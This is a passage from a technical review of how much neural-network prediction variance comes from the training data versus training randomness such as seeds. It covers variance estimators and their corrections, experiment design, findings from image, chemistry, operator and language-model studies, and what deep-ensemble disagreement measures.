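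It is therefore safer to estimate P from several seeds on the full dataset and use the resampled grid only for D. A simple way to check the rescaling is to repeat the experiment with two subset sizes, such as 50% and 80%. If the two rescaled estimates of D differ by more than their sampling error, the rescaling rule does not hold for that network.

Even the bootstrap can give a much smaller variance than fresh training sets. On an artificial curve with 100 training points, Jiménez and colleagues found an average variance of 0.041 across fresh training sets and seeds, but only 0.006 across an ensemble of networks trained on bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample used only 60% of the data, so the resampling method may not explain the whole gap.

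### How many training sets are enough?

The data part rests on only K row averages, however many seeds each row has. If the row averages follow a normal distribution, (K − 1)B divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives these 95% intervals:

| Training sets (K) | True variance of the row averages, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
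| 3 | 0.27 to 39 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 |

With five training sets, the true variance could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Twenty training sets narrow this to a factor of about two in either direction. The intervals would be wider for a heavy-tailed distribution. In Zhang and Chen's formula, the variance of the raw estimate is proportional to κ − 1, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A normal distribution has κ = 3, so a kurtosis of 9 would double the standard error relative to the normal case.

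These intervals are for the variance of the row averages, which in a nested design still includes P/J. An interval for the data share comes from the ratio of JB to W, which follows a scaled F distribution under the same assumptions. For the worked grid in its nested form, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 97%, so three training sets and four seeds give almost no information about which part is larger.

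Losing one run shows how fragile the answer is. Suppose that the first run on training set B crashed, so that the prediction of 12 is missing. Goda gives an unbiased formula, due to Sun and colleagues, for rows of unequal length. With J_k runs in row k and T runs in total, it is

D = [Σ J_k (row average − overall average)² − (K − 1)W] / (T − Σ J_k²/T)

where the overall average is over all T runs and W is the total of the squared deviations within rows divided by T − K. Without the missing run, the data part is 4.25 and the training part is 2, so the data share is 68% instead of 42%.

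Averaging over many test inputs makes the estimates steadier, but less than it would if the estimates were independent, because they all use the same K training sets. It is better to average the data and training parts separately and then take the ratio, because shares calculated input by input are very noisy where the total variance is small.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

With a budget of T = K × J runs, using more seeds per training set (J) leaves fewer training sets (K). The best split depends on whether the estimate includes the correction. Without it, J must grow with the budget, because more seeds are the only way to reduce the bias of P/J. Zhang and Chen find that the best K then grows as T^(2/3) and the best J as T^(1/3). If D and P are equal and the distribution is normal, 1,000 runs are best divided into 100 training sets with ten seeds each.

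With the correction, there is no bias to remove and a few seeds are enough. Goda notes that the best number of runs per row for Sun and colleagues' estimator stays bounded as the budget grows. For normal distributions the number is easy to work out. The variance of B is 2(D + P/J)²/(K − 1), and that of W is 2P²/(K(J − 1)). Combining them, and treating K − 1 as K, the variance of the nested estimate of D is approximately

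(2/T) × [J·D² + 2DP + P²/(J − 1)]

The first term grows with J and the last one shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives J = 1 + P/D. If the two parts are equal, the best choice is two seeds per training set, and if the training part is four times as large, it is five. (If the goal is the data share instead of D itself, the best number is one higher.) The table gives the standard error of the data part, as a percentage of its true value, for 100 runs in a nested design:

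| Training sets × seeds | Training part equal to data part | Training part four times data part |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 32% | 73% |
| 25 × 4 | 36% | 60% |
| 20 × 5 | 39% | 60% |
| 10 × 10 | 52% | 66% |
| 5 × 20 | 74% | 85% |

A 10 × 10 grid is not the best choice in either case, and 5 × 20 is clearly worse. Four or five seeds per row is a reasonable default when the ratio is unknown. Zhang and Chen suggest a pilot study that trains pairs of runs on a few training sets. In their numerical experiments, a pilot using a tenth of the budget was enough to choose K and J well.

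The choice between nested and crossed designs also affects precision. With 20 training sets, five seeds per set and P four times D, the crossed design cuts the standard error of D from 60% to 32% if a seed has the same effect on every training set, because the seed effects cancel when training sets are compared. But P must then be estimated from only five different seeds, which gives a standard error of 71%, compared with 16% for the nested design's 100 seeds. If P is all interaction between seed and training set, the two designs are equally precise. A crossed design therefore makes sense when D is the main interest, and extra seeds can be run on the full dataset to estimate P.

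### Negative estimates

Both corrected formulas can give a negative data part, although a true variance cannot be negative. If every prediction for training set B in the worked grid were 2 lower, the row averages would be 12, 13 and 12, and their variance, B, would be 0.33. The nested estimate would then be 0.33 − 0.78 = −0.44, while the crossed estimate would be 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.17.

Negative estimates of the data part are common in small grids when its true value is small. With five training sets, four fresh seeds each and normal distributions, the estimate is negative 56% of the time if the true data part is zero, and 39% of the time if its true share is 10%. A negative estimate therefore means that the data part is too small to detect with this grid, not that the calculation is wrong.

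When the estimate for a single test input is negative, it is reasonable to report zero with an interval. But an average over many inputs should include the negative estimates. Replacing them with zero removes errors in only one direction, so the average would be positive even if the data had no effect on any prediction.

### Comparing single networks with small ensembles

Huang and colleagues used a different calculation in their 2021 draft to find the true variances in their simulations. They generated 100 fresh training sets and compared two variances across them: V₁, for the prediction of a single network, and V_M, for the average prediction of an ensemble of M networks. The first equals D + P and the second D + P/M. Solving the two equations gives

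P = M(V₁ − V_M)/(M − 1)

D = (M·V_M − V₁)/(M − 1)

The ensembles had five members each. If V₁ is 5 and V₅ is 1.8, then P = 5 × 3.2/4 = 4 and D = (9 − 5)/4 = 1. The method doesn't require within-row variances, only the ensemble's average prediction and one member's prediction for each training set.

It is closely related to the nested formula. In the worked grid, the variance of the four-network averages is 3. Choosing one run at random from each row gives an average variance of 5.33 over all possible choices. The equations then give P = 3.11 and D = 2.22, as before. The estimate of D is still a difference between two noisy numbers, so it too can be negative.

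Training the single networks separately from the ensembles wastes information. If P is four times D, using 100 training sets for the single networks and another 100 for the ensembles of five takes 600 runs and estimates D with a standard error of about 37%. A nested grid of 100 training sets with six seeds per set also takes 600 runs, but its standard error is 24%.

Each training set must also have fresh seeds. If the single network always uses seed 1, its seed effect is the same in every row and drops out of V₁. In the worked grid, V₁ averaged over the four columns would then be 3.5, and the formula for P would give 0.67, which is only the interaction.

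## Which part is larger in practice?

Researchers who have trained such grids of networks have reached different answers. Neal and colleagues found that the training data cause most of the variance in wide networks with one hidden layer. Jain and Bates found that the seed causes most of it in image and text classifiers, and Yen and colleagues found that the initial weights often matter most in neural operators. They studied different kinds of network and split different quantities, so all three results can be right.

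### One hidden layer of increasing width

Neal and colleagues tested the textbook belief that larger models have more variance. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer, from very narrow to very wide, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of photographed house numbers. At each width they trained 100 networks, combining ten bootstrap samples of the training set with ten seeds. They used no weight decay (a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero), no dropout and no augmentation, and generally kept training long after the networks fitted every training example.

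Training variance was large in networks too small to fit the training data, then fell steadily as width increased. Data-sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. The widest networks therefore had much less total variance, and most of it came from data sampling. With only ten seeds per sample, plain averages would count about a tenth of the training variance as data-sampling variance. But that error would shrink as training variance fell with width, so it can't explain why data-sampling variance rose.

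A linear model with more weights than examples behaves in a similar way. Suppose it has N weights, with random starting values of variance 1/N. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so in every other direction they keep their starting values. If the training inputs are fixed and only their label noise varies, the variance of the prediction at x is

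Var(h(x)) = ‖x⊥‖²/N + σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁺x

Here x⊥ is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce, σ² is the variance of the label noise, X is the matrix of training inputs and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. The first term comes from the starting weights and shrinks as N grows if the length of x stays fixed. The second term comes from the data. Its average over m training inputs, of which r are independent, is σ²r/m, which stops growing once r reaches m, its maximum.

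For real networks, Neal and colleagues prove only that the variance from the starting weights is at most 2CL²/N, where C is a constant and L measures how strongly a prediction can respond to a change in the weights. This bound shrinks as N grows only if L grows more slowly than √N. The proof also assumes that training always reaches the same solution in the directions that matter. So width doesn't guarantee a small training part. In the very wide network that Huang and colleagues simulated, the training part was up to about eight times as large as the data part.

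### Image and text classifiers

Jain and Bates split the entropy gap for each test input into a resampling term and a seeds term. They used grids of 25 × 25 networks trained on randomly reweighted data (10 × 10 for ImageNet). They fitted a line through the origin to all the inputs, and its slope gives the ratio of the resampling term to the seeds term.

These ratios still need the correction for a finite number of seeds. With J datasets and J fresh seeds on each, and small differences between predictions, the resampling term is on average proportional to (1 − 1/J)(D + P/J) and the seeds term to (1 − 1/J)P. Dividing one by the other gives

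measured ratio = D/P + 1/J

The measured ratio is therefore too high by 0.04 with 25 seeds and by 0.10 with ten. (If the datasets shared their seeds, the excess would be smaller.)

| Task | Training examples | Measured ratio | Corrected ratio | Corrected data share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network trained from scratch | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 7% |
| ImageNet, network trained from scratch | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.20 | 17% |
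| AG News, fine-tuned language model | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Skin lesions, small network on fixed features | 900 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 38% |

About a third of the measured ratio on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet probably came from leftover training randomness. Correcting for this strengthens Jain and Bates's conclusion that training contributes more uncertainty than the data on all four tasks.

The slope can differ from the ratio of the two averages because the fit gives most weight to inputs on which the seeds disagree most. Suppose one input has a seeds term of 4 and a resampling term of 0.4, and another input has 1 for both terms. The slope is 0.15, but the ratio of the averages is 0.28. The table's shares therefore describe the inputs with the most training randomness better than they describe the average input.

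### Neural operators

Yen and colleagues trained about 46,000 neural operators of four types. A DeepONet combines one network that takes the input function with another that takes the position where the output is wanted. A variant replaces the position network with a shallow one built from polynomials. A Fourier neural operator works on the frequencies in a function, and a kernel neural operator uses learned weighted averages over the function's whole domain.

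One task was to turn a polynomial u into 0.5 · du/dx + 2u², and they trained networks on every combination of 50 datasets of 250 functions and 15 sets of initial weights. The other was to solve the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how materials separate into phases, with ten datasets of 500 functions and ten sets of initial weights. They varied the number of points of each output function used in training, and split the variance of each network's average test error.

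On the polynomial task with evenly spaced output points, the initial weights usually had the largest share and the choice of dataset had little effect. On the Allen–Cahn task, again with evenly spaced points, the shares depended on the architecture:

- **Fourier neural operators:** the initial weights accounted for over 80% of the variance at every resolution.
- **DeepONets with a polynomial position network:** the initial weights accounted for over 50%, except at the coarsest resolution.
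- **Standard DeepONets:** over 60% belonged to neither the initial weights nor the dataset.

The unexplained remainder (the interaction and any uncontrolled randomness) counts as training variance, so a large remainder does not make the data more important. The data shares may even be too high, because they come from uncorrected sums of squares. In a 10 × 10 grid of pure noise, that method would attribute 9% of the variance to the dataset, 9% to the initial weights, and 82% to the remainder. With a remainder of 60%, about 7 percentage points of the dataset's share would be noise.

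A source of uncertainty can also account for a large share of the variance when the total variance is small. On the polynomial task, the initial weights accounted for a growing share of the variance in Fourier neural operators as the resolution increased, while the total variance fell sharply. The networks' predictions became very similar, and most of the remaining difference came from the initial weights.

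Individual predictions depended on the dataset more than these shares suggest. Yen and colleagues asked whether the 15 networks trained on one dataset could predict the 80th percentile of the error across all datasets and initial weights. For average error on the polynomial task, the estimates were mostly within about 10% once the networks saw at least 75 output points. For single test functions, with 125 output points, they were much less reliable:

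| Architecture | Functions with an estimate more than 10% off | More than 30% off |
|---|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% | 16% |
| DeepONet, polynomial position network | 65% | 15% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% | 2% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% | 0.3% |

Some of these misses must come from estimating a percentile with only 15 networks. Yen and colleagues' explanation is that each dataset makes the networks better on some functions and worse on others, and that these differences mostly average out over a test set. Averaging hides the effect of the data here, as it hid the effect of the seed in the earlier example of two photographs. On the Allen–Cahn task the estimates for single functions were better, especially at low resolution, where usually fewer than one in ten missed by more than 10%.

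### A counterexample from chemistry

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) found a much larger data part. They trained small networks with two hidden layers to answer yes-or-no questions about the properties of molecules or materials, using nine datasets of 304 to 4,658 examples. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, each on its own bootstrap sample. Two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

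They then replaced each network with the average of five networks trained from different seeds on the same bootstrap sample. If training variance had been a large part of the total, the disagreement should have fallen noticeably. It changed by 0.6 points or less on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, which covers the heat stability of porous crystals, it fell by 4.6 points from about 22%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much variance comes from the data and how much from training. Disagreements happen mostly on inputs near the boundary between two answers, so their frequency should be roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction. Averaging five seeds should then multiply that frequency by √((D + P/5)/(D + P)), where D is the variance from the data and P is the variance from training. By this estimate, training accounts for less than a fifth of the variance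 on eight sets and about half on the ninth.

Prastalo and Jablonka also tried bagging, which averages networks trained on different bootstrap samples. Bagging five networks cut the disagreement by 40–54%, and they recommend it for making predictions more stable. However, their test treats each bootstrap sample as a new dataset, so a bagged ensemble of five is in effect trained on five datasets. Averaging five independent predictions cuts the standard deviation by 1 − 1/√5, or 55%, whatever the source of the variance. On three regression tasks, bagging cut the differences between predictions by 55–58% with five networks and by 29–32% with two, for which the same formula gives 29%. Someone with one real dataset can't average over five new ones, and a bagged ensemble will still reflect anything unrepresentative about the original sample.

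### Why the answers differ

| Study | Networks | How the data varied | Quantity split | Larger part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and colleagues | One hidden layer | Bootstrap | Variance of predictions | Data, when wide |
| Jain and Bates | Deep classifiers, and a small network on fixed features | Random weights | Entropy gap | Training |
| Yen and colleagues | Neural operators | New datasets | Variance of average error | Usually training |
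| Prastalo and Jablonka | Two hidden layers | Bootstrap | Changes of predicted class | Usually data |

The size of the data part varied most clearly with the type of network. It was largest in shallow networks that received ready-made inputs, including Jain and Bates's skin-lesion classifier, which had the highest ratio of their four tasks. It was smallest in deep image networks trained from scratch. Jain and Bates's news classifier falls in between, and its runs all started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer random. A deep network trained from scratch plausibly has more ways to fit the same examples, which would make its seed matter more. But none of these experiments varies depth alone while measuring both parts. Neal and colleagues found that total variance changes differently with depth than with width.

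Dataset size alone does not determine which part is larger. Jain and Bates repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% and 25% of the images, and the measured ratio was 0.21 and 0.22, compared with 0.11 for the full set. The data part was relatively larger with fewer images, but the training part still dominated with only 2,500. In Prastalo and Jablonka's largest set, which has 4,658 molecules, the data part dominated.

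Label noise may explain part of the contrast. Yen and colleagues calculated their training outputs exactly, so their datasets differed only in which functions they contained. The chemistry labels come from experiments, and errors in those labels would add to the data part of the uncertainty.

The effect of regularization is harder to judge, because these studies did not vary it separately. In the linear model above, weight decay would gradually erase the random starting values that cause the training variance. Neal and colleagues used no weight decay, which should have increased the training variance, but still found that the data caused most of the variance in wide networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* offers a more direct comparison in language models. Halving the weight decay and training for more epochs made single models worse but very large ensembles better, as one would expect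 if each model had more training variance for averaging to remove.

The resampling method can change the ratio as much as the choice of task does. After the correction for 25 seeds, Jain and Bates's ratio for CIFAR-10 is 0.07 with random weights but 0.20 with the ordinary bootstrap. Neal and colleagues also used the ordinary bootstrap, so some of the larger data part they found may come from the examples each bootstrap sample leaves out.

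Studies also differ in which random choices they vary. Yen and colleagues crossed only the initial weights with the datasets, but the effect of the initial weights can depend on the order of the data. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment that recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained a model with each of the 90 new pairings. A seed's original score, which measured how well its model generalized after fine-tuning, did not predict how its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Each pairing was run only once, so some of this may be uncontrolled noise. But in that experiment, a grid that varied only the initial weights could have missed most of what made a seed good or bad. Dufour and colleagues found a weaker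 interaction between such choices in their image generator. Combining the separate effects of initial weights, data order and training noise predicted a standard deviation of 0.50 in the quality score, compared with 0.44 when everything varied together.

### Language models

Training a large language model is expensive, so the available experiments usually vary either the data or the seed but not both, and mostly report benchmark scores.

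*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight random seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed, though one benchmark and the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, were relatively stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training followed a very similar course in most runs, with a few outliers.

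Changing the data seems to matter little once each sample contains billions of tokens. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three text collections and trained a model with 400 million weights on each sample. Models trained on samples from the same collection differed little in accuracy. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three copies of a model that was 90% trained finished training on separate data. Their average scores over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, although scores on one benchmark varied by 1.7 points. The copies shared most of their training, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing all the data. The sample matters more when there is less text. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found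 that, in a tiny language model, variation between runs on randomly drawn subsets fell quickly as the subsets grew.

Models with nearly the same loss can still make different predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a loss of 3.57 for a single model with 300 million weights, and an estimated 3.34 for an ensemble of infinitely many such models that differ only in their seeds. The ensemble averages the logarithms of the models' probabilities and rescales them. With this kind of average, the reduction in loss exactly measures how much the models disagree. Training randomness therefore adds about 0.23 to a single model's loss, even though that loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.008.

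That experiment measures training uncertainty on one fixed sample of 200 million tokens. It doesn't measure how much the predictions would change with another sample, so the data's share of the uncertainty remains unknown.

### A larger ensemble or more data?

Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. An ensemble of M networks has variance D + P/M, where D is the data part and P is the training part for a single network. Doubling the number of networks removes P/(2M). Doubling the data removes D/2, if D is inversely proportional to the amount of data and P does not change. Under these assumptions, doubling the number of networks reduces the variance more when M is below P/D.

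If we use the corrected ratios and treat the entropy gap as a variance, this limit is about 14 networks for CIFAR-10, five for ImageNet, three for the news articles and between one and two for the skin lesions. The advice is good for someone with a single CIFAR-10 network, but someone with two skin-lesion networks would already do better to double the data.

The changes in accuracy fit this. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83% to 89%, and averaging ten raised it on ImageNet from 55% to 59%. Accuracy on the news articles stayed at 94%. For skin lesions, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks malignant above benign cases, stayed at 0.81.

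But the calculation is too favourable to ensembles if more data also reduces the training part. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) argues that the predictions of any sensible algorithm should vary less across seeds as the training set grows, at a rate that is generally unknown. If doubling the data multiplies P by s, the limit becomes

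M = (2s − 1) · P/D

With s = 1, the limit is the same as before. With s = ½, it is zero, so doubling the data is better for an ensemble of any size.

Jain and Bates's experiment with fewer images gives a rough estimate of s, assuming that D is inversely proportional to the number of images and that they used 25 seeds throughout. The corrected ratio of D to P barely changed between 2,500 and 12,500 images, so P must have fallen about as fast as D, and s was close to ½. Between 12,500 and 50,000 images, D fell to a quarter of its value but the ratio fell only from 0.18 to 0.07, so P must have fallen by about a third. That gives s ≈ 0.8 and lowers the limit for CIFAR-10 from 14 networks to about nine.

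Evidence from fine-tuned language models is weaker. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a correlation of only −0.25 between the size of a task's training set and the variance of its scores across seeds. The tasks also differ in difficulty and label noise, so the correlation doesn't show how more data would change the variance on any one task.

More data can also help less than the formula predicts. Prastalo and Jablonka trained networks on 200 to 968 molecules from one of their sets. If variance were inversely proportional to the amount of data, the disagreement between networks should have fallen from 18.2% to about 8%. It was still 16.1% with all 968 molecules, and the decline was not steady.

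*Pre-training under infinite compute* compares the two options for language models. Its best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, reached a loss that the standard training recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match. Much of that gain came from better regularization. A single well-regularized model of the same size accounted for a factor of 2.09, and the other four models added a further factor of about 1.8. The fitted scaling laws predict that the ensemble's advantage, measured as a multiple of the data, will persist with larger datasets. If the curves share the same exponent and floor, the difference in loss should still shrink by about 15% each time the data doubles.

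More data can reduce bias as well as variance, whereas averaging over seeds leaves bias unchanged. Cost often matters more than bias or variance. One of Jain and Bates's CIFAR-10 networks took about half an hour to train, so an ensemble of nine takes under five hours, which is probably much cheaper than collecting and labelling another 50,000 photographs. Their skin-lesion networks took less than a minute each, but adding more after the first few removes very little variance, so any large reduction has to come from data on more patients.

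## What does disagreement within a deep ensemble measure?

Most people who want to know how far to trust a prediction train five or ten networks on their one dataset, rather than a grid of networks, and treat the differences between the predictions as the uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed this as an easier alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights.

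### The algorithm

In a regression task, each network has two outputs for an input x: a predicted mean μ(x) and a predicted variance σ²(x), which estimates the label noise there. For a training example with outcome y, the loss is

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x))

A high predicted variance makes errors cost less, but the logarithm penalizes it, so a network does best by predicting high noise only where its errors are large. The rest of the method is short:

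1. Give each of M networks (five by default) its own random initial weights.
2. Train every network on the full training set, shuffled separately for each.
3. Combine the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

The combined distribution has

mean μ* = (1/M) Σ μ_m

variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

The first term of the variance is the average noise estimate, and the second is the disagreement between the networks. In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) follow the usual practice of interpreting the noise term as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

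Suppose five networks predict means of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, and variances of 3, 4, 5, 4 and 4. The ensemble predicts the average of the means, 12. The label noise is the average of the variances, 4, and the disagreement is the variance of the means, 2, so the total variance is 6. This calculation of the disagreement divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of networks, M, which makes the result a fifth too small on average for five networks. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this and gives 2.5.

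A classifier needs no separate variance output. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities, and the entropy gap measures their disagreement.

### Why disagreement leaves out the data

All the members train on the same set S, so their predictions vary around the same average, m(S). With the M − 1 correction, their disagreement is an unbiased estimate of Var_O(h | S), the variance across seeds for that training set. The average of this variance over training sets is the training variance P. The data-sampling variance D is the variance of m(S), which cancels out of every difference between two members' predictions. Adding members therefore makes the estimate of Var_O(h | S) more precise but provides no information about D.

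Linear regression is the extreme case, because the starting weights do not affect the result. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) show in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that the members' disagreement is therefore zero, regardless of the size of the training set.

Jiménez and colleagues tested what this means for neural networks. Their reference was the two grids described earlier: 20 datasets by ten seeds for the artificial curve, and 100 by five for the taxi trips. The table compares the average variance of the reference predictions with that of deep ensembles (ten networks each for the curve) and of ensembles whose members each trained on a random 60% of the data:

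| Task | Training examples | Reference | Deep ensemble | Resampled ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | 100 | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Artificial curve | 500 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Taxi trips | 12,067 | 0.0129 | 0.0083 | 0.0082 |

On the taxi data, the reference variance splits into 0.0096 from training and 0.0033 from the data. The ensemble's 0.0083 is close to the training part, as expected. (If the variance within each subset was a plain average over five seeds, correcting it gives 0.0120 for training and only 0.0009 for the data.)

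The results on the artificial curve are harder to explain. Jiménez and colleagues found that the training part was larger than the data part at almost every test point, so leaving out the data part should have reduced the variance by less than half. But with 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was 83% below the reference. Differences in training may explain some of this, since the reference networks trained for 500 epochs and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500. The experiment supports the claim that deep ensembles understate the total variance, but the size of the shortfall on this curve does not measure the data part.

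### How shared errors become label noise

If all the members make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, but the mistake still appears in the other term. For a given predicted mean, the variance that minimizes the expected loss is the expected squared error at x:

σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

where f(x) is the true mean and σ²(x) the true label noise. Suppose the true mean is 10, the label noise has a variance of 4, and every member predicts 13. Each member will then estimate a noise variance of 4 + 9 = 13, and the members will agree perfectly. The user would conclude that the outcome is very noisy and that better training cannot help, when in fact better training could remove 9 of the 13.

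This is why the networks in the earlier example overestimated the noise on the left of the artificial curve. Increasing the training set from 100 to 500 points reduced the ensemble's average error in estimating the noise standard deviation over the curve from 0.235 to 0.122, but the estimate on the left remained far too high.

The formula also implies that some disagreement counts twice. The squared error (f − μ_m)², averaged over members, equals (f − μ*)² plus the disagreement, so the noise term includes both the shared error and the disagreement. Real networks follow the formula only roughly. A network that overfits its training outcomes makes small errors on them and predicts too little noise.

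The noise term can also be wrong without any shared error in the mean. Caldeira and Nord trained ten networks to calculate gravitational acceleration from simulated measurements of a pendulum. When the noise in the measured periods ranged from 1% to 5%, the ensemble predicted about the same relative noise for every test case. It began to distinguish noisy cases from clean ones only when the range was wider. Disagreement among the networks also did not rise enough on pendulums far outside the training range.

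In language models, shared errors are probably a large part of the uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a model's avoidable loss into a "visible" part, which averaging the members' log-probabilities removes, and an "invisible" part, which it does not. The invisible part includes the effects of the architecture's limits and, when members are trained on the same text, the effect of that text. For one family of models trained on web pages, the paper's fitted curves imply that a model ten times larger has about 31% less visible loss and 42% less invisible loss. Disagreement therefore covers a growing share of the uncertainty as models grow, although the share's size depends on an uncertain estimate of how unpredictable text is.

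### Can one dataset be enough?

The usual defence of deep ensembles is Bayesian. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. One dataset is enough to estimate the uncertainty from limited data, because the posterior is wide when many functions remain plausible. Suppose we estimate an average from n measurements with noise variance σ². With a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance is σ²/n, which is also the variance of the estimate across fresh datasets. If an ensemble's members were draws from the posterior, their disagreement would include the effect of limited data.

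The argument that ensemble members are close to draws from the posterior relies on the shape of the loss. Different seeds lead to different low-loss regions, so the members may represent the posterior better than many networks from a single region would. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) observes that random initialization works well without the bootstrap that originally motivated such ensembles, and investigates whether these regions explain why.

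Ordinary training does not guarantee that the members spread out as the posterior does. In linear regression, they do not spread out at all, although the posterior has a width. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that, in this case, two changes to training make an infinitely large ensemble match the posterior exactly. Each member trains on outcomes with fresh noise added, of the same variance as the label noise, and regularization pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior. For neural networks, Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020), in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*, derive conditions under which similar changes move the members closer to the posterior. A standard deep ensemble makes neither change, so reading its disagreement as posterior uncertainty requires assuming that random starting weights produce the right spread, that the prior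 is sensible and that the model can represent the truth.

Good predictions don't establish that assumption, because an ensemble can predict well even if its disagreement is much smaller than the posterior's. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports that large plain ensembles consistently beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data similar to the training data, which is a reason to use the plain ones.

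Jain and Bates defend deep ensembles without treating the members as posterior draws. They prove that the entropy gap across bootstrapped training sets approaches the Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the dataset grows. The seeds term made up most of this gap in all their experiments, so a deep ensemble that captures this term should come close to measuring the whole gap.

The ensembles captured most of the seeds term. Their entropy gap was 84–98% of its size on the four tasks, and the two measures ranked the test inputs almost identically. The share of the total gap that the ensembles capture also depends on the data part. Based on the corrected ratios from the previous section, that share is roughly 92% on CIFAR-10, 77% on ImageNet, 66% on the news articles and 52% on the skin lesions.

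The link to Bayesian uncertainty is weaker than these figures suggest. The proof assumes a large dataset, a model that can represent the truth, and weights that the data can identify, and Jain and Bates acknowledge that the last two are doubtful for deep networks. It also treats training as finding the best-fitting weights for each bootstrapped dataset. If those weights are unique and training always finds them, the seed has no effect, so the seeds term is zero. Networks whose seeds term dominates are therefore far from meeting the proof's conditions. The experiments show that a deep ensemble can approximate the bootstrap estimate, but the match between the bootstrap and Bayesian estimates is unproven for such networks.

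The random seed does not always cause most of the variance, either. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares two sets of networks in a simulation based on measurements of protein structure. Networks in the first set all trained on the same outcomes, while each network in the second trained on outcomes with new random noise. With fewer than 5,000 examples, the noise in the outcomes caused most of the variance, and its effect was still significant with much more data. The comparison changed only the outcomes, so it excludes any variance from drawing new inputs.

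### Why not resample the data for each member?

Bagging makes the members differ in training data as well as seed, but it often makes the ensemble less accurate and doesn't separate the two sources of disagreement.

The loss of accuracy comes at least partly from missing examples, since each member sees only about 63% of the distinct ones. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared the options on image classifiers, with four members on the two CIFAR tasks and five on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly:

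| Task and network | Single network | New seeds, same data | Bagging, same initial weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

Training with new seeds on the full data gave the best result every time. In the last row, an ensemble of five bagged networks did worse than one network trained on all the data. To find the cause, Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, 63% of the original set, and saw similar drops in accuracy. They concluded that the missing images reduced accuracy more than the duplicates did.

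Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that bootstrapped ensembles were no better than simpler ones even after adjusting for the number of distinct examples. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since missing examples may explain why bagging does harm, while varying the data may add too little useful variety to help. Accuracy can also fall when no example is missing. Jain and Bates's ten-member ensembles averaged 55% on reweighted versions of ImageNet, compared with 59% on the original.

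Bagging had a lower squared error than new seeds alone in a study with much less data. Convery, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Virtual Diagnostic of Particle Accelerators*, predicted the shape of an electron beam's current from 4,046 measured pulses, a fifth of which they kept for testing. An ensemble of 16 bagged networks gave the best result. However, the ensemble that varied only the seeds drew its initial weights from a different distribution than the bagged networks did, which could explain some of the difference.

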